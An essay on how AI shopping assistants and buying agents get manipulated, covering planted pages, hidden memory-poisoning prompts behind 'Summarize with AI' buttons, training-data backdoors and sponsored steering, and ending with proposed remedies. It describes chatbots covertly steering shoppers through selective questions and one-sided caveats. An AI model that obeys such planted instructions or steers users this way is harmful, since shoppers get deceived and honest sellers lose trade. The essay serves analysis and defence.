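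The vendors guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask an assistant about the company's earnings will see the tailored version. It is hard to see how a vendor could verify this sales promise. It can test the assistants with its own questions, but it can't see investors' conversations, and the same question often gets different answers. If the promise were even half true, it would be more alarming than the Apollo-9 case, because a listed company has published accounts and usually some independent news coverage, while nothing honest had been written about the wristband.

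### One page with nothing to contradict it

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, got Google and ChatGPT to repeat made-up claims as fact within 24 hours by publishing one page on his own website. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes writing a post that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, placed him first, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots*, a February 2026 newsletter item, reports that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claims as fact.

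The interview provides some confirmation from outside the BBC. Germain had also invented a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the host typed that subject into Google, the AI summary described two of the fictional officers, with their names and cities.

Nothing competed with either page. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, which made the subject easy to dominate. Search specialists call such a gap a data void. The assistants' mistake here was to repeat one person's unsupported claim about himself in the tone they would use for an established fact, not to count copies as confirmation.

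A planted page may fail when it has to compete with other pages. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that said she had won a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because other pages already mentioned his title. These included several blog posts and his own BBC article, which explained that the claim was false. If he is right, the hot-dog story had become a small false consensus that nobody planned, and an article debunking it had helped create it. But this was only one attempt, and Germain's explanation is a guess.

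It is unclear how many shopping questions fall into a data void. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* links the problem to Google's statement that roughly 15% of searches in 2025 were ones nobody had made before, but a new question can still have good sources. The first person to search for an office chair for a tall cellist with a bad hip might find hundreds of relevant pages. A new chair from an unknown company is closer to a real void, because the company may have written nearly everything about it.

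### Instructions aimed at the assistant

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies had added a hidden second request, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Many assistants can store facts about a user between conversations. If the assistant stores the company's request as the user's preference, it may favor the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

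Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests were designed to store whole passages of marketing copy in the assistant's memory.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviors people had reported in its assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred when it tested them. Its most striking example, a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a biased recommendation, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks. But the number of companies that tried this is probably well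 above 31, because people also click these buttons on websites without anyone emailing them a link.

A hidden instruction of this kind reaches fewer people than planted pages do, since it affects only those who clicked. It can also leave the web pages unchanged, so a shopper who opened every page the assistant retrieved might find a fair range of opinion and still not learn why the assistant preferred one company.

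### Impostor shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tested how often assistants send shoppers to the wrong store. For each of 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the brand, which other sellers stocked it and whether it had regional websites. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Across all 6,795 answers, the figure was about 9%.

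An answer counted as including a risky site even if the assistant only mentioned the site or warned against it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the assistants recommended the site as a place to shop in 57% of these answers and warned the shopper away in 9%. The remaining 34% included the site without a warning. The assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers and listed one without a warning in another 3%. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated website the official store of the fashion brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

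Podqi has a commercial interest in high numbers, since its customers are brands that fear impostors. It also defined risky sites broadly, counting shops that impersonated a brand, suspected counterfeit sellers, and abandoned web addresses, which are harmless unless a fraudster takes them over. Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky sites in 16% of answers, but ordinary shoppers may ask such questions less often. The 4–15% range therefore doesn't measure how often a typical shopping question leads to a scam.

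Podqi's test also doesn't show that anyone manipulated the assistants. They sometimes invented regional stores for brands that had none, which is an ordinary error. Manipulation is also uncertain in an earlier case, from June, when the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's answers. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, reports that Anna Jones of Ask Silver suspected deliberate poisoning. That is possible, but a search might also return a fake shop because it closely resembles the real one.

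### Web pages and training data

Several accounts of these cases confuse planted web pages with poisoned training data, the text a model learns from before its release. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the Chinese firms as poisoning "training data". But in the Apollo-9 demonstration, the assistant repeated an article about two hours old. Developers don't retrain and release a model that quickly, so the assistant must have found the article through retrieval rather than learned it in training.

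Caixin's article adds to the confusion by citing 2025 research by Anthropic as evidence of how few documents it takes to distort an assistant's answers. The researchers put 250 malicious documents into the training data of language models to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. The models produced gibberish when the user's text contained the phrase and behaved normally otherwise.

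The figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many web pages a seller would need, because a shopper asking for a good wristband doesn't type a secret phrase, and the seller wants the assistant to give a recommendation, not gibberish. Germain needed only one page, on a subject nobody else had covered. Changing what an assistant says about a famous phone might take more than 250.

A planted page affects an answer only while the search step can find it, and a suspicious reader may be able to open the page. A backdoor is part of the model, so it remains after the documents that created it disappear from the web, and the answer cites no page that would reveal it.

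### How common manipulation is

The clearest demonstrations used subjects about which no honest information existed. Most shoppers, however, ask about products that real people have bought and reviewed, so planted pages have to compete with genuine ones.

Established brands seem harder to displace. In Podqi's test, risky sites appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. This fits Chen and Koudas's finding that search results matter more for obscure vendors. However, fake shops and planted reviews are different problems, so one may be rare where the other is common.

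Sellers also seem to be trying to influence answers about real products. Germain says he found companies shaping what assistants say about health products and personal finance, and BGR lists cannabis gummies, hair-transplant clinics and firms selling gold for retirement accounts among the BBC's examples. These cases show that the practice extends beyond stunts. But a reporter looking for manipulation picks suspicious-looking cases, so these examples can't show how many other answers are affected.

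Other figures measure how exposed assistants are to sellers' writing. BGR reports that the marketing firm Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for various recommendations in a December 2025 study and found that it relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time. Ahrefs classed about a third of these as "low authority". In his interview, Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post, one that ranked the company first, in about 44% of cases. Such a post is biased, but anyone who opens it can see who wrote it, and the company may deserve first place. Neither figure measures how many pages were deceptive or how many answers were wrong because of them.

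A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company's AI summaries were "99% spam-free", according to BGR. Even if that is accurate, the spam rate could be much higher for shopping searches, where manipulating an answer can earn money. For example, if one search in ten were about what to buy and all the spam were in those searches, a 1% spam rate overall would mean that 10% of shopping answers were spam.

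The size of the industry is also a poor guide to how common manufactured agreement is. Jungco cites research that put the Chinese GEO market at about 250 million yuan ($36 million) in 2025, but some of that money presumably paid for clear product pages and accurate specifications, and some for services that didn't work.

To produce a reliable rate, researchers would need a representative sample of the questions people really ask. They would also need to know who paid for the pages behind each answer, which sellers deliberately hide, and what the assistant would have answered without the planted pages. If ErgoChair commissions ten blogs and the assistant ranks it second, it might have ranked second anyway.

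The evidence is also skewed towards successful manipulation. GEO firms advertise their best results, security and brand-protection companies publish the threats they find, and journalists have more reason to write about a trick that worked than one that failed. But the most effective manipulation may have gone unnoticed, so the known cases could make the problem look either larger or smaller than it is.

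Any rate would also go out of date quickly. Podqi ran two rounds of its test in September 2026, and the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first to 7% in the second.

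## How trust turns a manipulated answer into harm

Even an exact rate of manipulated answers would not show how much harm they do, because an answer that praises an overpriced chair costs nothing if the reader ignores it. The expected loss to buyers is roughly:

expected loss = questions asked × share of answers manipulated × share of users who follow × loss per purchase

Suppose shoppers ask an assistant a million questions about what to buy, and sellers have manipulated 1% of the answers. If 20% of the people who get a manipulated answer follow it and each loses £30, then 2,000 people lose £60,000 in total. If 60% follow it, 6,000 people lose £180,000. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the share of manipulated answers.

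"Follow" should count only people who buy the product because of the answer, since anyone who would have bought it anyway loses nothing through the manipulation. The loss per purchase is the difference between what the buyer got and what they would have bought after an honest answer. An average can obscure large differences in harm, since an overpriced chair might cost someone £30 and a carbon monoxide alarm that doesn't work could lead to a death.

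The calculation also treats the share of manipulated answers as fixed, but that share probably rises with trust. Suppose ErgoChair can pay £4,000 for a campaign that changes the answers to 1,000 questions, and it earns £12 on each extra sale. The campaign brings in £2,400 if 20% of users follow the answers and £7,200 if 60% do. It is profitable only if more than a third of users follow them.

More trust therefore gives more sellers a reason to manipulate. If tripling the share of people who follow the answers also tripled the share of manipulated answers, to 3%, the loss would be £540,000, nine times the original figure. The real increase might be smaller, because sellers compete for the same few places in an answer and platforms may spend more on filtering spam as losses grow.

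Greater trust in assistants can still leave shoppers better off overall, because most answers in the example are honest and people who ignore them miss out on savings. If each person who follows an honest answer saves £2, raising the share who follow from 20% to 60% saves shoppers about £770,000 more, even with 3% of answers manipulated. That outweighs the extra £480,000 they lose. If each person saves only 50p, the extra savings are about £190,000 and shoppers end up worse off.

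### Whether a steered assistant changes what people choose

Experiments can measure the share of people who follow a manipulated answer more easily than they can measure the other factors. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one. The researchers had 528 people in the UK spend up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then say which they would buy. They had told the assistant to subtly favor *Norwegian Wood* with some people and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others, without lying.

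About 36% of participants would have switched books if the assistant had favored the other one. This figure compares assistants that favored opposite books. The study had no neutral assistant, but one would presumably have produced choices between those two results, so favoring one book changed the choices of about 18% of people on average.

When asked, 39% of participants did not say that the assistant had tried to influence them, although the researchers had told them in the instructions that it acted for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. The steering also worked on people who noticed it. But the purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers had deliberately picked two similar books by one author, so people had little reason to resist.

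In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people had a far larger choice, from a catalog of 5,495 books. Sixty-one percent of people whose chatbot promoted sponsored books chose one, compared with 22% of people who used a search page. A third group used a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In that group, 27% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly more than on the search page. Each group had about 400 people, and picking at random would have given 20%. Talking to a chatbot therefore made little difference unless it argued for particular books.

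The chatbots rarely had to invent anything, so a shopper who checked every statement might find nothing false. Instead, the chatbots added caveats and warnings to the other books far more often than to the sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and they described the other books more flatly. Both habits were better predictors than praise of whether a shopper chose a sponsored book, but the chatbots decided when to use them, so the link may not be causal.

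The loss per purchase in this experiment was probably small. In each group, between 30% and 39% of people kept their book when the researchers offered $1 instead, and the groups did not differ significantly. This makes sense because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched the request, so the sponsored books were about as suitable as the rest. In a real market, the maker of a bad product may have more reason to pay for promotion than the maker of a good one.

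An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks, which *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) calls "selective elicitation." Suppose ErgoChair has an excellent headrest and a short warranty. The assistant asks whether the shopper wants a headrest but never brings up warranties. The shopper answers truthfully, and the assistant recommends the chair that best fits the answer. The paper tested this only in a synthetic setting, so its results show that it can work, but not how often it happens or how much it harms real shoppers.

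In all of these cases, whoever runs the assistant does the steering. A seller who plants web pages has much less control. The assistant may repeat the praise on those pages, but the seller can't tell it to criticize rival chairs or to answer a shopper's objections. The 61% figure is therefore probably too high for planted pages, and none of these experiments measured how many people follow an answer based on such pages.

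### Choosing a car with AI or a search engine

People can also follow a wrong answer that nobody manipulated. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in the US to pick cars for a delivery business. In each of five rounds, participants had to choose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and 51 used an AI tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in text without links.

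The last round was designed to include a likely model error. For the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with the seats down.

| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choices in the four easy rounds | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices in the last round | 93% | 47% |
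| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

In the last round, the AI tool gave 27 people a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them went back to check a figure after seeing the mistake. The other 24 got correct information and chose the right car. Whether the answer was correct often depended on how people worded the question. Most of those who asked one question and got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's own question, while people who rephrased it tended to get the right answer. Users of both tools rated the results as equally reliable.

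In the loss model, 100% of people followed the wrong answer, an extreme figure taken from one question. Participants earned $4 whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to check. Someone spending their own money on a car would surely look further. The experiment also dates from spring 2023, and current assistants can search the web and are much less likely to confuse two cargo figures.

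People with the search engine did well because the correct figures were easy to find. They might have made mistakes too if a carmaker had spread a false figure across many websites. The experiment compares a faulty AI tool with a working search engine, so it can't show which is safer when someone has manipulated the pages both rely on.

A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, tested whether a warning would make people check. Some participants saw measurements highlighted in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. In a round designed to produce errors, 53–58% of people who saw the highlighting chose the right car, compared with 26% of those who didn't, mainly because more of the people who saw it asked a follow-up question. The researchers had set up the task so that errors and low probabilities usually coincided. An assistant that copies a figure from a planted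 page might assign it a high probability, in which case the figure would not be highlighted.

### Are AI answers worse than rigged rankings and fake reviews?

Sellers bought search rankings and fake reviews long before chatbots existed. AI answers add to the harm only if manipulation works better through them or reaches people it didn't reach before.

One reason to expect this is that an answer shows fewer options than a results page, with no rival sources beside it. A fake review on a retailer's site often sits near an angry genuine one, but an assistant may blend both into a sentence about "generally positive" feedback. Wen and colleagues add that asking the assistant to explain itself doesn't help much, because the same hidden process produces the explanation.

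A chatbot can also sell in ways that a ranking can't. Werner and colleagues point out that it can ask what a shopper needs, adapt its pitch and offer new reasons to buy when the shopper hesitates. They compare the chatbot to a human salesperson who can talk to millions of people at once.

Manipulation could also give many people the same bad advice. Wen and colleagues argue that when everyone relies on a few systems, a small change in which pages a system retrieves can redirect a whole market. Their own test provides some evidence against this. They put 30 questions and reworded versions of them to seven OpenAI and Google models and recorded which websites the answers cited. With the Gemini models, rewording changed the set of websites every time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that repeating a question also produces quite different product lists. Shoppers who ask about office chairs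 may therefore get less uniform advice than people who see the same page of search results. This makes any one planted page less reliable for the seller, although GEO firms respond by writing pages for many versions of a question.

AI answers are also harder to contest in public. A buyer whose chair collapses can post a one-star review on the product page, where the next shopper will see it. An AI answer has no public review page, and other users never see the conversation. Complaints to the company can work. Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* reports that some copycat shops disappeared from ChatGPT's results after OpenAI learned of them. But a person had to recognize the fraud and report it first. Public reviews can still affect AI answers indirectly, since an assistant may retrieve them later.

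However, shoppers in the research described earlier turned down about six in ten AI suggestions, and most shoppers say they compare the advice with other information. People also lose money through older channels. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* reports that UK banks recorded £118.1 million in losses in 2025 from purchase scams, in which people pay online for goods that never arrive or turn out to be very different. This was the highest figure yet. The article is about fraud on social media, and the total doesn't show how much of the loss, if any, involved AI answers.

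In the e-book experiment, still the most direct comparison, the rigged search ranking hardly changed what people chose, while the persuading chatbot changed it a great deal. But people were also more likely to notice the chatbot's bias. They were scored on how accurately they named the promoted books, with zero for anyone who saw no bias. Chatbot users averaged 18% and search page users 3%.

Salvi and colleagues did not put fake reviews on the search page, so their result compares a sales pitch with a list that had no sales pitch. An AI answer that only puts a seller's product first is probably no worse than a rigged ranking, but one that argues for the product is worse than a rigged ranking. These experiments didn't test whether such an answer is also worse than a page of convincing fake reviews.

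### Who bears the loss

The loss model includes only buyers' losses. Honest sellers lose too, because each person who buys the ErgoChair on bad advice would probably have bought another chair. If 2,000 people switch and the other makers would have earned £15 on each sale, those makers lose £30,000 on top of the buyers' £60,000. Part of this total is a transfer from honest firms and their customers to the ErgoChair's dishonest maker.

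Small changes in wording can shift sales noticeably when software chooses what to buy. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, which then chose among eight products. The rewritten product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the model, though only a quarter of the individual rewrites made a significant difference. The other seven sellers lost that share even though none of the products had changed.

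Once one seller manipulates assistants' answers, the others have a reason to do the same. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) describes earlier research in which web pages written to manipulate assistants made them promote one seller's product and discredit competing products. As more sellers used the technique, assistants recommended all of the products less often. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better by manipulating, whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if none did.

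Manipulation may also hurt honest advertisers. Wen and colleagues expect firms that hide promotion in neutral-looking content to outperform those that pay for labelled adverts. They base this on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where sellers of good cars drop out because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

The damage to the supply of information could last longest, because a false page remains after the sale. Suppose an assistant recommends the ErgoChair because of planted reviews. A blogger asks the assistant for the best chair and publishes its answer. The next assistant finds the blog and counts it as one more source in the chair's favor, so the false consensus grows without the seller paying for it.

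Parts of this loop already exist. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that criminals were using language models to rewrite product listings copied from Amazon and other retailers, partly to make their fake shops rank higher in search results. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, published in November 2026, reports that scammers now use AI to produce convincing copies of real shops, and that AI shopping agents often can't tell them from the real ones. Neither report traces a claim from an AI answer to a new web page and back into a later answer, so how often the full loop occurs is unknown.

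AI answers might also reduce the amount of honest information. A magazine that buys chairs to test usually pays for them with income from readers who visit its site. If most of those readers read only the AI summary, the magazine may test fewer chairs, and planted reviews would face less competition. The fall in clicks is well documented, but it is only plausible that less testing will follow.

### When the assistant does the buying

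Some AI assistants, usually called agents, now buy products as well as recommending them. According to CBS News, millions of Americans ask AI agents to make purchases for them. If the user doesn't approve each purchase, nobody checks or rejects the recommendation. The share who follow it becomes 100%, and the loss in the invented example rises to £300,000. Users can recover some of that by returning products, but only if they realize something is wrong.

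Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a small market in which AI agents bought and sold real goods for the company's staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without ever asking anyone to approve a deal. The staff were trading with colleagues, so the test provides little evidence about how agents cope with dishonest strangers.

Agents often make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. The payments company Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance for a simulated customer who had a list of needs but mentioned only some of them. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that the agents succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, succeeded 82% of the time. In some failures the agent suggested nothing suitable, which was harmless, but in many it bought the wrong product. Visa is building payment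 services for such agents, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

Vague instructions can also lead AI shopping agents to miss the best price. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* that the models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had a loose instruction and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. An agent that tries to save time or computing costs could behave similarly, and a seller could exploit that by making the unit price tedious to find.

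Other tests measured how easily sellers and platforms can influence an agent. Allouah and colleagues at Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI found that moving a product from the bottom row of a page to the top multiplied its odds of selection by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect. The models also avoided products labelled "Sponsored" and preferred those labelled "Overall Pick". This preference penalizes sellers who disclose their payments and gives other sellers a reason to hide theirs.

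Buecheler and colleagues measured such influence by the price increase it could offset. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. When the prices were equal, six kinds of added text each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time, so they seemed equally powerful. But the weakest of the six could offset a price increase of only 1.6%, while the strongest could offset 21.4%.

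This is a rare measurement of the loss per purchase. On a £140 coffee machine, 21.4% comes to about £30. This is an upper estimate because a best-seller claim may be true, and popularity is some evidence of quality. The researchers also limited the models to one-word answers and tested mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o. An agent that can check the claim before buying might do better.

People fall for misleading claims too, so the relevant comparison is between an agent and the shopper it replaces. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which players spend points to uncover hidden prizes and then choose a basket. Misleading hints swayed the 14 models in the study more than they swayed people. The game is very different from shopping, but the result gives no reason to think software is immune to sales tricks.

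How often AI shopping agents fall for fraud varies widely between models. OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that some buying agents fell for scams in a marketplace Microsoft simulated that year. In Manic's *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026), which covered 6,156 shopping runs with nine models, agents bought the fake deal in 37% of runs, though Claude Opus never did. Replacing the human check with an agent could therefore protect a hurried shopper if the agent reliably rejects fraud, but would otherwise remove the last safeguard.

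The company that runs the agent may be a bigger problem than any seller. In the Princeton and University of Washington flight-booking test described earlier, 15 of the 23 models favored the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026). More care with web pages wouldn't help in that case, because the bias comes from the company itself.

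Agents could also make purchases more uniform than AI answers do. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a good fitness watch with no other requirements, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Some stapler brands never sold. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted market shares and changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. If millions of people used one agent, a seller who found a phrase that worked on it could influence all of their purchases until the next update.

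Roberts notes that it remains unclear who is liable when an agent makes a rogue purchase or commits fraud. A buyer who never saw the product page may have to argue with the shop, the bank and the agent's provider about a choice that none of them made.

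## Ways to bring trust closer to reliability

Settling who is liable for a rogue purchase may compensate the buyer, but other remedies could prevent the purchase. Each remedy can be judged by whether it makes answers harder to manipulate and whether it helps people follow right answers more often than wrong ones. A spam filter that removes planted reviews can do the first even if no shopper has heard of it. A warning that makes people equally wary of every answer does neither.

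### Removing copies before the model reads them

An assistant could group the retrieved pages that copy one another and show the model only one page from each group. If ten pages reprinted the same review, the model would receive only one of them and would not need to discount the copies itself.

Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real news articles to which they had added true and false claims. For each claim, a program went through the articles in order of publication and looked for copies of earlier ones. It compared the text first, but because that misses reworded copies, it also checked the names, dates, numbers and quotations, and treated an article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new. The idea is that someone who rewrites an article usually keeps its facts, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to find another witness or figure. A language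 model then judged each claim from either all the reports, up to ten, or one report per group, where a group is an original article and any copies of it.

| Share of claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| False, copied almost word for word | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
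| False, reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two coordinated sources that don't copy each other | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

With phi4, the filter blocked most of the copied falsehoods but lost about two percentage points of true claims. The figures for word-for-word copies overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had found those copies with the same text-matching program that the filter uses. The figures for reworded copies don't have this problem.

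With the filter, Llama 3.2 accepted ten percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those. When the false claims came from coordinated sources, the filter removed none of the false reports but still removed copies of true ones. It therefore raised the share of false claims among those Llama accepted from 23% to 30%.

A seller's obvious next step would be to coordinate reviews without copying text. ErgoChair, for example, could give ten writers the same brief and have each write a separate review. The Apollo-9 articles were probably closer to reworded copies with invented details, because one program wrote them all, so a filter for copied text might have caught some of them.

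The filter also missed most ordinary borrowing. Metales and colleagues tested the name-and-number check on 63 pairs of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, and it flagged only 11. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent pairs. Reviews based on one press release may well look like the 63 pairs, since each reviewer adds a price or an opinion.

The test on real articles included only the two small models. In a simulation that also included two Gemini 2.5 models, a simpler filter reduced acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. The drop in accepted falsehoods was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to accept a claim from a single report anyway.

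Deleting pages also discards any new information in partial copies. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the strongest recent models combined dependent reports almost perfectly once the dependent ones were identified, so an assistant using such a model might do better to keep the pages and label the groups that depend on each other.

Some companies say they already filter their sources. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao filters sources in several layers and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. On October 17, 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek opened its search service to other companies and said the service screens out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. The commentator 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, points out that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can recognize every manipulation. He also notes that some GEO firms profit from what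 assistants can't yet detect, so better filters would put some of them out of business.

### Weighing sources and declining to recommend

An assistant could also give more weight to sources with a good record. If a laboratory's verdicts on chairs are right 90% of the time, a favorable verdict multiplies the odds that a chair is good by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Favorable reviews from three independent reviewers who are each right 65% of the time together multiply the odds by only 6.4. Favorable reviews from ten unknown blogs that are each right half the time would leave the odds unchanged.

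Sellers can exploit reputation weighting by targeting the respected source. If there is a 10% chance that ErgoChair paid for the laboratory's verdict, the verdict multiplies the odds by 4.8 instead of 9. Weighting by reputation also penalizes honest reviewers who are new, and the assistant needs a way to learn each source's record.

Current models may not respond to a source's reputation as expected. When Metales and colleagues attributed three copies of a false report to Reuters, AP and the BBC instead of invented outlets, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. The models may have treated identical text from three rival newsrooms as suspicious, which would be reasonable. When the reports were worded differently, the famous names made almost no difference. According to Caixin, Anthropic thinks the most durable solution is to train models to judge for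 themselves how far a source deserves trust.

When the evidence is weak, the assistant can decline to recommend anything. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much a good recommendation saves the buyer and how much a bad one costs. If a good one saves £20 and a bad one costs £30, the assistant should recommend a product only when the chance that it is good exceeds 30 ÷ (30 + 20), or 60%. In the earlier calculation with a 10% chance that the seller had arranged every review, three favorable reviews gave a 71% chance that the chair was good, and ten unanimous ones gave 53%. The assistant should therefore recommend the chair after three reviews and decline after ten. For a carbon monoxide alarm, with the loss set at £1,000 and the saving still £20, the threshold would be 98%.

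Models do decline to answer when given the option, but seeing copies of the same report can make them do so less often. When phi4 saw a single report of a false claim and could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims. After seeing three copies, it answered "unsure" for only 4% and called the rest true. An assistant therefore has to account for copies before it decides whether it knows enough to answer.

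Metales and colleagues tested a simpler, fixed rule that accepted any claim found in at least two separate groups of reports, with no model to judge it. The rule accepted 1% of the falsehoods copied word for word and 99% of those from coordinated sources. It also rejected half of the true claims, because those came from a single origin. It would likewise reject accurate claims about a new chair that had only one careful, honest review. This would do less harm if the assistant declined to recommend the chair but still reported what the review found.

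### Saying how much evidence there is

Filtering happens out of sight, so it can't tell a shopper which answers deserve more trust. The wording of the answer can. Here is an invented recommendation in the usual style:

> The best fitness band is Model X. Reviewers praise its accurate heart-rate sensor and two-week battery life.

The same evidence could support a different answer:

> Model X might suit you, but there is little independent evidence for it. Nine of the pages I read recommend it. Six repeat the maker's press release, and two are from shops that sell it and use the maker's description. The ninth is from a magazine that says it bought the band and wore it for a month. So I can trace the praise to two sources, the maker and the magazine. The magazine measured nine days of battery life, not fourteen. I found no test of the heart-rate sensor by anyone who doesn't sell the band.

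The second version still helps someone choose. A buyer who mainly wants long battery life learns that the advertised figure is doubtful, and a buyer with a heart condition learns that nobody independent seems to have checked the sensor. Extra copies of the press release would no longer make the band look better, so there would be less reason to plant them.

Reporting the number of separate origins works only if the count is right. If the assistant failed to recognize that the six pages were rewrites, it might report seven separate origins, and that precise but false number could persuade more people than "reviewers praise it" does. Saying that it found no sign of a shared origin is safer than calling the pages independent.

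Wen and colleagues propose putting similar information beside the answer. A "Why this answer" panel would link each claim to the passage behind it, and an "Alternative evidence" switch would show the results of a separately constructed search for the same question. The switch could reveal some pages the assistant read but left out, which ordinary citations don't.

The second answer is also closer to what two leading developers say they want. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to convey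 neither more nor less confidence than it has and to volunteer information the user would want. Claude is also meant to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions and to be skeptical of content from unreliable websites.

The first answer about Model X doesn't meet the standards in either document, because it sounds more certain than the evidence allows and doesn't mention who is selling. But adding caveats to everything would also conflict with OpenAI's ranking, which ranks a correct answer lower if it is hedged.

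These documents describe intentions, and a model could follow both as well as it can and still mistake ten commissioned blogs for ten independent opinions. A company that builds a shop's chatbot on someone else's model also adds its own instructions, and Salvi and colleagues easily got leading models to promote sponsored books.

### When caveats do more harm than good

Caveats can lower trust in good answers as well as bad ones. Wen and colleagues set out this objection to labels that disclose commercial influence. Any label will sometimes be wrongly applied or omitted, and readers may trust a labelled answer less whether or not it is true.

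This is hard to do, as the example of the hypothetical assistant in the discussion of calibration shows. That assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. Suppose a caveat reduces the share of people who follow an answer to 40%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Where the caveat appears | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
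| Nowhere | 72 | 17 | 75 |
| On every answer | 32 | 8 | 44 |
| On 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| On 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 68 | 12 | 76 |

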